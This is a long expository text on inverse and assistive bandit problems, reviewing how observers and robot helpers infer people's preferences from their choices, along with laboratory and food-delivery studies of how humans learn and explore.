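In the inverse bandit problem, an observer tries to work out how good each arm is by watching which arms a person chooses, without seeing the rewards. Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, the observer cannot intervene.

Chan and colleagues inferred the four success rates from five choices by each simulated person. They did this once with the correct model of the person and, for the learners, once more assuming noisy optimality. Each inference gives a probability distribution over the success rates, scored by the logarithm of its density at the true rates. Before any choices, all combinations of rates are equally likely, so the score is zero. A negative score means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

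| Actual person | Score with the correct model | Score assuming noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.55 | 1.55 |

For three of the five learners, an observer who assumes noisy optimality becomes so overconfident that their estimate ends up worse than the prior. Suppose a person chooses the same arm in the first two rounds. If the person is noisily optimal, there is a 99.8% probability that this arm is the best of the four. If the person is an ε-greedy learner who values untried arms at 0.5, the first choice was random and the second suggests only that the first result was good. The probability is then 39%, up from 25% before the first choice.

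Even an observer who knows the policy exactly can learn almost nothing about the success rates from five choices by a person who follows Thompson sampling or UCL. For these people, modelling learning helps the observer by preventing false conclusions.

### Training a robot to assist

Because the best robot policy is hard to calculate, Chan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which retains information from one round to the next. In each round, the network received the robot's previous pull and the person's latest suggestion, and produced a probability for each arm. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the network to increase the person's total reward, training it on 100 batches of 5,000 simulated runs.

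The robot never saw the rewards, but the training algorithm could use them because it ran the simulation. To train a robot this way on real people, a designer would first have to record how much they enjoyed each outcome.

Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each kind of person and tested the pairs in 100,000 runs. Assistance significantly reduced regret for all the learners except the Gittins person, who already learned best alone. The win-stay-lose-shift person's regret fell to 3.5, close to the Gittins person's unassisted regret of 3.2. Since assistance added 3.75 rewards, the win-stay-lose-shift person's unassisted regret must have been about 7.25. The result agrees with Proposition 5, which shows that a robot can work out every reward from this person's suggestions.

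The Gittins person earned 0.71 less reward with assistance than without it. A robot that copied every suggestion would have caused no loss, so training did not find the best policy. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls running a standard solver for hours to confirm that the trained policies were optimal in some of the project's environments.

### When the robot has the wrong model

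Chan and colleagues then paired every robot with every kind of person. The table shows how many rewards each robot added or lost over 50 rounds, compared with the person acting alone. Each row is the kind of person the robot was paired with, and each column is the kind it was trained for. WSLS stands for win-stay-lose-shift.

| Actual person | ε-greedy | Thompson | UCL | WSLS | Gittins | Noisily optimal |
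|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.60 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.66 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| UCL | 1.76 | 2.51 | 2.43 | −1.19 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| WSLS | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.75 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.28 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.17 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

Only the robot with the correct model helps the ε-greedy person. The largest loss in the table, 3.95 rewards, comes from treating this person as noisily optimal, even though the two kinds of people can behave much alike. A robot that models the person as noisily optimal has good reason to settle early on the person's favourite arm, but a learner's early favourite may be the wrong one.

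Three of the robots trained for other kinds of people each add less than one reward for the win-stay-lose-shift person. They presumably miss most of the information in this person's suggestions because they do not treat every switch as a sign of a bad result. The robots trained for Gittins and noisily optimal people each reduce this person's total by about two rewards.

The choice of robot matters less for the person who follows Thompson sampling. Four robots help this person, by at most 0.66 rewards, and the two that do harm are again those trained for Gittins and noisily optimal people. The UCL person benefits from every robot except the one trained for win-stay-lose-shift, and is the only learner helped by the robot trained for noisily optimal people. This may be because the UCL person's choices include a lot of random noise, which a robot can filter out even if its model of how the person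 learns is wrong.

Every robot harms the Gittins person, who needs no help. The noisily optimal person benefits from every robot except the one trained for a Gittins person, which lowers their reward by 3.09.

Chan and colleagues write that assuming a Gittins person hurts performance "across the board", though their table shows a gain of 0.74 for the UCL person. They do not explain the harm. It may occur because the Gittins person makes no random choices, so a robot trained on this person never learns to discount such choices. If a noisily optimal person suggests a worse arm by mistake, the robot may treat the suggestion as evidence about the rewards.

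The robot trained for an ε-greedy person helps everyone except the Gittins person. If all six kinds of people were equally common, it would add 0.72 rewards on average, while the robot that assumes noisy optimality would lose 0.81 and the one that assumes a Gittins person would lose 1.15.

Mistaking a learner for someone who knows their preferences is usually worse than the reverse. When the person is ε-greedy, a robot that assumes they are noisily optimal earns 6.08 less reward than one with the correct model. When the person is noisily optimal, a robot that assumes they are ε-greedy earns 1.22 less. The same asymmetry holds for win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and UCL, but not for the Gittins index. A designer who is unsure whether people know their preferences should therefore generally assume that they are learning, but the choice of learning model still matters.

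Small differences in the table mean little because training was imperfect. In three rows, a robot with the wrong model slightly outperforms the one with the correct model, which could not happen if training had found the best robot for each person. The losses of two to four rewards are harder to attribute to imperfect training.

### What makes a person easier to help

A robot can find the best arm only if the person's suggestions carry enough information about it (Proposition 6). Chan and colleagues tested whether this information predicts how well assistance works. They measured the mutual information between the best arm and the person's first five actions, and compared it with the regret over all 50 rounds when a robot helped.

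Across 12 policies, the amount of information people conveyed had a correlation of −0.82 with their regret when assisted. Most of the policies were versions of ε-greedy or Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so they provide weaker evidence than 12 unrelated policies would. Within both families, less random people tended to be easier to help. Randomness can help a person learning alone to explore, but a robot can do the exploring instead, and random suggestions make it harder to tell what the person has learned.

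The trained robots discovered this division of labour themselves. It is easiest to see in the preemptive arrangement, where the robot learns from the person only by letting them pull an arm. A robot trained for an ε-greedy person goes through three stages:

1. It explores, pulling all the arms so that the person can form a good estimate of each.
2. It observes, letting the person choose and inferring which arm they think is best.
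3. It exploits, pulling that arm for the remaining rounds.

A robot trained for a noisily optimal person skips the first stage because that person has nothing to learn. Chan and colleagues identified the pattern by inspecting individual runs and did not measure how often it occurs. They found that assistance lowered regret for simulated people who followed the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL strategies, both in this arrangement and when the person and robot took turns. Assistance that ignored the person's learning was again worse than no assistance in almost every case.

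### Helping a person who avoids risk

The learners simulated in 2019 all judge their rewards accurately. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a person who follows a version of UCB but distorts rewards and probabilities as described by cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. For instance, this person weighs losses more heavily than gains and gives small probabilities too much weight.

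The robot observes which class of outcome occurred, but not what it was worth to the person. It can count how often each arm has led to each outcome. In every round, it estimates the outcome values that best explain the person's past choices, given the person's distorted view. It then corrects these values for the distortion and pulls the arm that appears best.

Koller and colleagues tested this robot on two problems, each with two arms and 300 rounds. In the first, the riskier arm was better on average. An unbiased UCB learner earned 100.4, the risk-averse person earned 82.0 alone, and the person and robot together earned 84.1. The robot closed only 12% of the gap, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

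In the second problem, the safer arm was better. The risk-averse person earned 161.4 alone, more than the unbiased learner's 155.9. The robot reduced the risk-averse person's earnings to 159.2, so correcting a bias can hurt someone whose bias suits the situation.

These are modest results for a robot that was given the exact form and strength of the bias. The method also treats caution as a mistake. If a person actually prefers a reliable lunch to a gamble with a higher average, a robot that corrects for their caution overrides that preference.

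### Measuring preferences when the policy is known

Other work on the inverse bandit studies how much an observer can learn without intervening. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) points out that researchers have studied the inverse problem much less than the problem of choosing well. It lists only one earlier work that directly considers the inverse problem, and leaves out both Chan and colleagues and Guo and colleagues.

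Guo and colleagues, whose lower bound shows that better learners reveal less, also found estimators that nearly reach the bound. These estimate which arm is best and how much worse the others are. If the learner follows UCB, the observer looks at the last time the learner chose a worse arm before returning to the best one. At that moment, the average reward plus the UCB bonus was almost the same for both arms, so the difference between their average rewards is close to the difference between their bonuses. The observer can calculate that difference from how many times the learner had chosen each arm.

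Suppose a diner who plans for 1,000 lunches uses a bonus of √(2 ln 1000 / nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of visits to place i. By the last visit to B, the diner has eaten there 40 times and at A 400 times. The bonuses are then 0.59 for B and 0.19 for A, so an observer who has seen none of the rewards estimates that A is better by 0.40.

The observer must know the diner's formula to do this calculation. If they know its form but not the constant in front, they can still recover the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one place falls twice as far short of the best as another. A simpler method, which counts the visits to each place but ignores their order, does not converge to the right answer even with unlimited data.

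Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated rewards and on realistic simulations of experiments, such as a search for the charging method that gives the longest battery life. The learners were algorithms. Guo and colleagues left open how to handle learners who choose partly at random, as people do.

A person cannot try every item in a large catalogue, so an observer also needs to generalise. Guha, James and colleagues, in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, assume that each item's average reward is a weighted sum of its features and try to recover the weights. Their learner tries items in phases and eliminates the worse ones after each phase. Items that survive until the last elimination must be nearly as good as the best item, and the observer can calculate how large the gap could be. The observer picks a varied set of these items and fits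 the weights to their estimated rewards.

They also tested the method on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with a recommender system as the learner. The system chose films for a user, and the observer inferred the user's tastes from the recommendations. The test shows that an observer can recover someone's preferences from the behaviour of an algorithm that serves them, but not that the method works on a person's own choices.

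### Measuring preferences when the policy is unknown

An observer who does not know the learning policy can infer much less. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret goes to zero. They prove that this observer can identify the best option but cannot, in general, tell how good the others are.

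The proof uses a learner who chooses the same arm in every round. This learner has no regret whether the other arms are equally good or worthless, and the observer sees the same choices in both cases. However, the observer can use the learner's previous choice as their prediction of the best arm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret then exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

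The result is more positive for a learner who follows the softmax rule with a fixed β and whose value estimates converge to the true rewards. In the long run, how often this learner chooses each arm depends on the arm's true reward. If β = 2 and the learner chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, then A's true reward is higher by (1/2) ln(80/20), or about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error goes to zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough.

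This learner is informative because they never stop choosing worse arms, so their average regret does not go to zero. The observer also has to know β, because otherwise someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks the same as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

An observer often needs to know only what the person would choose after learning. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) propose discarding the early choices, which Guo and colleagues use as evidence, and imitating the later ones. Their setting is a contextual bandit, in which the available options and their features can change from round to round. The observer looks for feature weights that reproduce as many of the later choices as possible.

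The method works if the learner's later choices are wrong with probability at most η, where η is below one half. If an imitator matches these choices less often than a perfect chooser would, its error rate is at most the difference between the two matching rates divided by 1 − 2η. For example, a difference of four percentage points means an error rate of at most 5% when η = 0.1, but up to 20% when η = 0.4. Discarding more early choices reduces η but leaves less data.

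Under these assumptions, the observer's error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, about as fast as the error of a learner who sees the rewards. However, the assumption about later choices fails for a diner who has settled on the wrong restaurant. Discarding this diner's early lunches would remove the only evidence that they ever tried the better one.

Petriconi and colleagues infer a learner's value estimates from its choice probabilities, without needing to know its exact policy. In simulations, their method gave usable estimates for several randomised policies, including Thompson sampling, while the learner was still exploring. A single choice does not reveal its probability, so in one set of simulations the learner made between 500 and 2,000 choices before updating any value estimates, and the observer counted how often it chose each arm.

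Petriconi and colleagues' general bound allows an error of about nine percentage points in each probability, at 95% confidence, even with 500 choices per batch over 20,000 rounds. People do not normally make hundreds of choices without learning from any of them. The researchers suggest that pooling information across successive rounds could reduce the number of choices needed, and warn that the recovered estimates could expose sensitive preferences.

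### Chan's later criticism

Chan has since criticised the 2019 paper's setting as so simple that the results may be uninteresting. The original project, which Chan began as an intern in 2017, also covered environments in which actions change the situation a person faces. After a machine learning conference rejected it, the team narrowed it to bandits. Chan writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that this "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting".

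The criticism applies more to the successes than to the lock-in example, which Chan still regards as the main contribution. The lock-in example needs only one case in which ignoring learning causes permanent harm, and such cases still exist in richer environments because a bandit is a special case of them. But a robot that can help someone choose among four unchanging arms may fail when today's choice affects tomorrow's options.

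Chan's second complaint is that the paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to human data. This is the more serious problem for the table of wrong models, because the same robot can add 3.75 rewards for one kind of person and lose 0.60 for another. A designer who doesn't know how real people learn can't tell which row applies. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in the original paper and called for research on the learning strategies people use.

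Chan also points out that the paper offers no obvious way to turn the idea into practical algorithms, because it relies on a neural network to find a policy in simulation. The later work on inverse bandits has produced explicit procedures, but they require a known policy, a known degree of randomness, or far more choices than most people make. By 2022, the standard method among AI developers was to train a model of human preferences and then optimise a neural network against it. Chan notes that this method does not explicitly account for the fact that people may be uncertain about their own preferences.

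## How well bandit models predict people's choices in the laboratory

Psychologists have long given people bandit problems to play, usually with keys or pictures as arms and points as rewards. These experiments provide the human data that Chan and colleagues' simulations lacked. The experimenter sets and records every reward, so researchers can check how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards.

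Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, did this for about 618,000 choices that 862 people made online. On each trial, a person pressed one of four keys and saw a reward of 1 to 100 points. A block lasted 150 trials, and most people played five blocks. The average reward of each key drifted by about three points per trial and tended weakly to return towards 50, so a key that gave high rewards early on could give low rewards later.

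People learned from the rewards. They averaged about 67 on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and always choosing the best key scores 100.

### Finding which assumption fails

Eckstein and colleagues began with the delta rule, which moves the value estimate of the chosen arm part of the way towards the latest reward. They compared 48 versions and kept the one that best predicted people's choices. That version adds forgetting, which makes value estimates fade back towards their starting level, and perseveration, a tendency to press the same key again regardless of the reward.

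The researchers fitted each model to the choices of 690 people and tested it on those of 86 others. The score is the geometric mean, across trials, of the probability the model gave to the key the person pressed. The researchers interpret it as the percentage of choices predicted. Guessing scores 25%. The best classic model scored 60.6%, and an unrestricted recurrent neural network scored 68.3%. People's choices therefore contain regularities that the classic model misses, but the network's score does not show what they are.

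Eckstein and colleagues built hybrid models that kept the layout of the classic model but replaced its equations with small neural networks that could take any form. If the hybrids predict choices better, the classic equations were wrong, and if they don't, the problem is the information the equations receive. The team then gave the networks more information, one kind at a time.

| Model | What determines the new value estimate of the chosen key | Score |
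|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | Latest reward and old estimate, combined by the delta rule | 60.6% |
| Flexible version | Latest reward and old estimate, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| Context model | The same, plus the estimates for the other keys | 65.4% |
| Memory model | Latest reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | No separate estimate; past choices and rewards combined in any way | 68.3% |

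The flexible version predicted choices almost no better than the delta rule. After training, its update rule was nearly linear, much like the delta rule. The delta rule is therefore about as good as any way of updating a single running estimate for each key, and the mistake is to assume that people keep only that estimate.

Adding context helped because people judge a reward against the alternatives. A person who expects 10 points from the other keys may value 50 points differently than someone who expects 90. Adding memory improved the model's predictions further, until they were no longer measurably worse than the unrestricted network's, even though the model's structure is still restricted. It handles rewards and past key presses separately, adds the two results, and lets the estimates for unchosen keys fade at a constant rate.

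### What people seem to remember

The memory model calculates a key's new estimated value without using the old estimate. Larger rewards produce higher estimates, and memory determines how strongly the estimate responds to the reward. Some parts of this memory reflect only the last few rewards, while others reflect the whole block and so indicate how large the rewards have generally been. The same reward also produces a higher estimate late in a block than early on, which makes people more likely to switch keys at first and to stay with the same key later.

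The classic model's errors are clearest in how people respond to trends. Suppose one key gives a reward of 40 and then 60, and another gives 80 and then 60. Starting from an estimate of 50 with a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule ends at 52.5 for the first key and 62.5 for the second, so it predicts that a person is more likely to stay with the second. In the data, however, people were more likely to stay with a key whose reward had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue.

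People's choices also followed longer patterns than the classic structure allows. They pressed the same key 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 4.5 times in simulations of the flexible version, and were about twice as likely as the simulations to try all four keys one after another. Eckstein and colleagues interpret this as long periods of exploitation broken up by short, systematic checks of the alternatives.

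In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of regularity in a form that people can read. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite short computer programs, and they selected programs first for accurate predictions and then for simplicity. In one of their five datasets, people played a four-key game like Eckstein and colleagues'. On this dataset, the most accurate programs beat the best handmade model by 5.8 percentage points and came within one point of a recurrent network.

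In the simplified programs, the latest reward replaces the old estimate of the chosen key, and the estimates for the other keys drift towards the recent average reward. This would explain the response to trends. If a key gives 80 and then 60, its estimate is 60, but the earlier 80 has raised the estimates of the other keys, making them more tempting. Kasenberg and colleagues found in the data that a high reward on the latest trial encouraged people to repeat a key, while high rewards from that key two to ten trials earlier encouraged them to switch.

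Two of the programs also contained an unusual form of perseveration, in which pressing a different key even once erases the tendency to repeat the previous one. In standard models, the longer someone has used a key, the more likely they are to return to it after trying another. But in the data, the chance of returning rose with the number of consecutive presses until about five, then fell.

One objection to the memory model is that Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everyone. A network with a rich memory can use a person's early choices to infer what sort of player they are, so part of its advantage may come from capturing differences between people and not how each person learns. Eckstein and colleagues accept that this may contribute to their main results, but their further analyses indicate that it does not explain them. Kasenberg and colleagues fitted their programs' parameters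 to each person separately and still found a large improvement, which makes the objection less serious.

Accurate prediction is also weak evidence about how a person learns. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained networks on simulated learners who faced four drifting arms. On the scale used above, one network scored about 68% with the rewards as input and 62% without them, although the learners' choices depended on those rewards. So a network can predict a learner well without the information that drives the learning. The response to trends is better evidence against the classic model, because the model predicts an effect in the wrong direction.

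### Working memory and habit

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) proposes how people could gradually come to choose better arms without keeping running averages. Its model combines working memory, which is fast but holds little and fades quickly, with a slow habit process that does not use the outcomes of choices.

In Collins's main task, people see between two and six pictures, one at a time and many times over, and learn which of three keys is correct for each. They soon become almost perfect with two pictures but improve gradually with six. Researchers had attributed this gradual improvement to delta-rule reward learning.

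Collins tested that explanation by looking at mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. Someone who learns from rewards lowers their estimate of a wrong key each time they press it, so their next mistake should tend to be the wrong key they have pressed less often. People behaved this way when the set had few pictures, but with six pictures the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, people's late mistakes with larger sets were mostly the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

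A model with working memory and reward learning could not reproduce this pattern, even when Collins let the reward-learning part ignore bad results. The model that fitted best treats every result in the slow part as if it were a success. In terms of the delta rule, it replaces the reward r with 1:

Q ← Q + α(1 − Q)

Q now measures how strongly a person associates a key with a picture, rather than how good the key is. Pressing a key strengthens the association even when the key is wrong. This model fitted best in all six datasets from the main task, and a model of the same kind fitted best in a seventh, where feedback was sometimes misleading. Together the datasets cover 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia.

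In Collins's simulation of a two-armed bandit, a player with only such a habit did no better than chance. When working memory had half the influence over choices, it led the player to the better arm somewhat more often. The habit strengthened whichever choice the player made most, so the player ended up strongly preferring the better arm. This behaviour looks much like reward learning. The test based on repeated mistakes can't be used here because with two arms there is only one wrong choice.

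Collins does not completely rule out reward learning. A model with working memory, habit and reward learning fits less well but can reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and other forms of reward learning might also explain that pattern. The task also requires people to remember correct answers, which may use working memory more than comparing good and better options does.

In both Collins's account and the memory model, people rely heavily on particular recent results and tend to repeat choices for reasons unrelated to reward. Collins describes this tendency as a habit that builds up slowly, while the perseveration that Kasenberg and colleagues describe can vanish after one switch. The tasks may explain this difference, since the right key for a picture never changes in Collins's main task, whereas the best key changes in a drifting game.

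Habit makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. An observer who assumes that people choose what they prefer, apart from random errors, counts each repeated choice as further evidence that the person likes the option. If Collins is right, some of that repetition happens only because the person has chosen the option before.

### Forgetting when nothing has changed

Discounting old rewards makes sense when the arms' reward rates drift, but people also do it when the rates are stable. Zhang and Yu's *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 451 people at the University of Amsterdam each played 20 games. Each game had 15 choices among four arms, whose success rates stayed fixed throughout the game.

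Zhang and Yu compared models in which people believe that success rates are fixed with models in which people believe that, before each trial, an arm keeps its rate with probability γ and otherwise gets a new one. The models with changing rates predicted choices better with every decision rule Zhang and Yu tried. In the best-fitting model γ was 0.81, so people acted as if each arm changed about once every five trials and had only a 35% chance of keeping its rate for five trials in a row.

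Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because the screen showed every past success and failure for each arm. People seem to expect change by default, which is sensible in much of life but made them discard good evidence in these games.

The knowledge gradient, a partly short-sighted planning rule, fitted people's choices best. For each arm, a person using this rule estimates how much one more try would improve all later choices, as though it were the last chance to explore. They add this benefit to the arm's expected reward and choose the arm with the highest total.

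Suppose a diner has had three good lunches out of five at place A and one out of two at place B, and assumes that each place's success rate stays fixed. If they began by treating all success rates as equally likely, they now expect a good lunch 57% of the time at A and 50% at B. Another lunch at B would change their later choices only if it were good, which would raise their estimate for B to 60%, above A's. The chance of switching to B adds an average of 1/70 of a good lunch to each later visit. Choosing B today gives up an average of 1/14 of a good lunch, so the diner should try B if more than five lunches remain after today's.

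Zhang and Yu found that the knowledge gradient, combined with forgetful beliefs, predicted people's choices better than ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift or the optimal policy. Its lead over ε-greedy was small when both used forgetful beliefs and parameters fitted to each person. ε-greedy matched people's choices better than the knowledge gradient early in a game, but worse later. Win-stay-lose-shift failed partly because people often left an arm that had just given a reward, especially in the early trials.

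### Directed and random exploration

In what psychologists call directed exploration, a person deliberately chooses the option they know less about, as in UCB. In random exploration, their choices become more variable, as in Thompson sampling when they are unsure of the options' values.

In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) separated directed from random exploration in an experiment with 31 people. Participants chose between two arms, each labelled as safe (paying the same amount every time) or risky (with payments that varied around a fixed average). When one arm was safe and the other risky, people favoured the risky one more than its expected reward justified, which indicates directed exploration. When both were risky, differences in expected reward affected their choices less than when both were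 safe. This suggests random exploration, though the effect was not quite statistically significant in such a small group (p = 0.07).

Tomov and colleagues combined the two in one formula for the probability of choosing arm 1:

P = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is how much better arm 1 looks than arm 2. RU, or relative uncertainty, is how much less certain the person is about arm 1 than about arm 2, as a difference in standard deviations. TU is total uncertainty about both arms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the sum into a probability. The formula describes a version of UCB if the last term is dropped, and Thompson sampling if only the last term is kept.

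The combined formula fitted people's choices better than UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and both of those fitted better than a softmax rule that ignores uncertainty. Its fitted weights were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005. If the arms look equally good, and the person is certain about arm 2 but their estimate of arm 1 has a standard deviation of four points, the formula predicts that they will choose arm 1 about 76% of the time. If arm 1 also looks four points worse, it predicts that they will still choose it about half the time.

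How much people explore also depends on how many choices they have left. In the Horizon Task, people play two slot machines whose average payoffs they don't know. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, which controls how much people know about each machine, and then allows either one free choice or six. When people have only one free choice, they can't use what they learn from it because no choices follow. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 people and confirmed that, on the first free choice, people favoured the less familiar machine more and chose more variably when they had six choices than when they had one.

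Luo and colleagues then asked whether this extra variability was random or followed a pattern that the standard model was too simple to detect. Neural networks fitted the choices better than the standard model, so some of the apparent noise was predictable. But choices in short games were still easier to predict than those in long games. Networks given each participant's identity correctly predicted 81.9% of first free choices in short games and 75.9% in long ones, a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 6.1 for the standard model.

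The gap already existed in people's first game, and it remained when the networks could carry information over from earlier games. In long games, people became more predictable as they had fewer choices left. This is good evidence that people choose more randomly when information is more useful to them. However, a network can find patterns only in the data it is given, so some of the apparent randomness may have causes that the experimenters did not record.

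People do not always seek out what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) removed rewards from the exploration phase so that people had no reason to exploit. Their 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards, to learn which deck had more of a given colour. On each trial, they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. After exploring, they took a test and were paid for correct answers.

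Participants usually chose the table they were less sure about. But on the roughly one-fifth of trials when they knew least about both tables, they chose the one they knew better. They switched at about 92% of the highest possible uncertainty, when a perfect reasoner who had seen the same cards might be only two-thirds sure of the answer for each table.

Abir and colleagues suggest that people avoid uncertainty in this situation to save mental effort. The evidence is indirect. Participants who avoided uncertainty more also tended to repeat their previous choice, and they repeated choices faster than they switched. Better learners also avoided uncertainty more, but among people equally inclined to approach uncertainty in general, those who avoided it more in this situation did worse on the test. Forgetting instead made people's choices more random when they had not visited either table for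 a while.

### No textbook policy fits

The experiments give strong evidence that people learn from rewards, but none of the learners that Chan and colleagues simulated matches their choices. People leave winning arms too often for win-stay-lose-shift to describe them. They adjust their exploration to the number of choices left, which an ε-greedy learner with a constant ε does not. They forget too much to follow the Gittins index, explore too randomly for pure UCB, and favour unfamiliar options too consistently for pure Thompson sampling.

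The closest match to real people is probably the UCL person, who adds both a bonus for uncertainty and random noise to the value estimates. If so, that is encouraging, because most of the robots in Chan and colleagues' table helped this person. But the UCL person has no habits, does not respond to trends and does not expect fixed arms to change, so the gains may not carry over to real people.

Forgetting weakens Proposition 2, which depends on the person's averages approaching the true ones. If people discount old results, their estimates keep fluctuating, and by the time the robot returns to a neglected arm, they may have discounted most of what they had learned about it.

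Other findings are more favourable to a robot helper. If the latest reward largely replaces the old estimate, a person's next choice should reveal more about that reward than an averaging learner's would. A win-stay-lose-shift person is easy to help for the same reason, but the effect is weaker here. The robot would still have to distinguish a response to the reward from a tendency to repeat the last choice. It should also expect more random choices early on, when the person has many choices ahead, and give those choices less weight.

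### Points in a game are not tastes

In all these experiments, participants see how good each outcome was. Someone who reads "79 points" does not have to decide how much they enjoyed it, and 79 is better than 60 for everyone. A diner has to judge a Romanian meal for themselves, perhaps while tired or in good company, and may be unsure how much they liked it. A bandit model of preferences assumes that people register enjoyment much as they register points, and a game with points cannot test that assumption.

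Eckstein and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour with no bonus for good performance, so the points may not have mattered much to the players. The players did well, so they were trying, but some of their switching may have been out of boredom, since losing points did not reduce their pay.

Trials in the laboratory also follow each other much faster than choices of restaurant do. In Eckstein and colleagues' game, people had up to four seconds to choose, and the next trial began less than two seconds after they did. At that speed, people can hold the last few rewards in working memory. Working memory doesn't last the days between restaurant meals, so people choosing where to eat must use some longer-lasting memory, which might work more like a running average.

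Finally, people's choices in these games do not affect the rewards each key offers. The drifting keys resemble changing tastes in that their rewards change over time, but they drift in the same way whether or not anyone presses them. The games therefore leave out how people tire of an option, or acquire a taste for it, by choosing it repeatedly.

These differences limit what the experiments show about preferences, but they also make the experiments informative about learning. Because researchers know the rewards, they can tell when someone has left a good arm by mistake. With real meals, the same switch might be a mistake, an attempt to try something new or a change of taste. Directed exploration is the easiest of these findings to look for outside the laboratory, because it predicts which unfamiliar options people will try, and records of food orders show what they tried.

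## Food delivery orders: customers who explore as the models predict

In the laboratory, people tend to favour options they know less about, even when those options look slightly worse. *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (Schulz, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same behaviour in 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 customers placed with Deliveroo, an online food delivery service. Two of the researchers worked in Deliveroo's data science team.

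Otto, Devine and colleagues (2022) later reused the data in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*. They report that the orders come from February and March 2018 and cover 30,552 restaurants and 180 types of cuisine in 197 cities. The average customer therefore placed about eight orders, or one a week, and the average city had about 155 restaurants. UCB in its usual form starts by trying every arm once, which would take this customer about three years, so no real diner could follow it.

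### From orders to arm pulls

Each restaurant is an arm, and each order is a pull. The reward is the customer's rating of the order, from one to five stars. An order counts as exploration if it is the customer's first from that restaurant, and as repetition otherwise. According to a Deliveroo report quoted by The Caterer, a hospitality trade magazine, 70% of delivery orders go to restaurants the customer has already used. If the same share held in these data, two or three of an average customer's eight orders would be exploratory.

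This definition misses some exploration, because someone who orders an unfamiliar dish from a familiar restaurant is also trying something new. It can also overcount exploration, because a customer's regular restaurant looks new if they last ordered there before the two-month record began, unless the analysis uses older records or covers only new customers.

To test for directed exploration, researchers can check whether customers choosing among new restaurants that look equally good favour the ones they know less about. Counting how many new restaurants customers try is not enough, because they might pick one at random or because it was at the top of the list.

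Gershman (2017) warns in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* that this test is difficult because people choose good options more often and so know more about them. In a simple comparison, customers would seem to avoid uncertainty when they were only returning to restaurants they liked. An analysis has to separate the two influences by estimating both how much a customer expects to like each restaurant and how unsure they are about it.

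### What customers did

Schulz and colleagues first reported their findings in a 2018 preprint, *Exploration in the wild*. Customers made better choices as they gained experience. Orders from new restaurants turned out worse on average than orders from familiar ones, partly because people reorder only from restaurants that have pleased them. A customer deciding what to eat tonight can still expect a worse meal from a new restaurant, because the alternative is an old favourite.

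Customers considered uncertainty as well as expected reward, and preferred lesser-known restaurants. Their choices were more varied after a bad order than after a good one. Schulz and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero for someone who always orders from the same restaurant and two bits for someone who divides their orders evenly among four.

The greater variety after bad orders is weak evidence for any particular policy. A UCB customer tries more restaurants after a disappointment because their favourite no longer stands out, but a win-stay-lose-shift customer also switches after a bad meal. The preference for lesser-known restaurants is stronger evidence for UCB, because win-stay-lose-shift does not predict it.

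Customers also explored more in cities where the average restaurant was better. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to lower risk, since an unfamiliar restaurant is less likely to disappoint where most restaurants are good. This makes sense only if the gap between a customer's favourite and the average restaurant is smaller in those cities. If the gap is the same, customers give up just as much, on average, by trying somewhere new.

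The comparison between cities is also less reliable than the number of orders suggests, because it rests on 197 cities that differ in many ways. For example, the restaurants a Deliveroo customer can order from depend on their address, and customers in large cities have more to choose from. They may try more restaurants for that reason alone, whatever the restaurants' quality.

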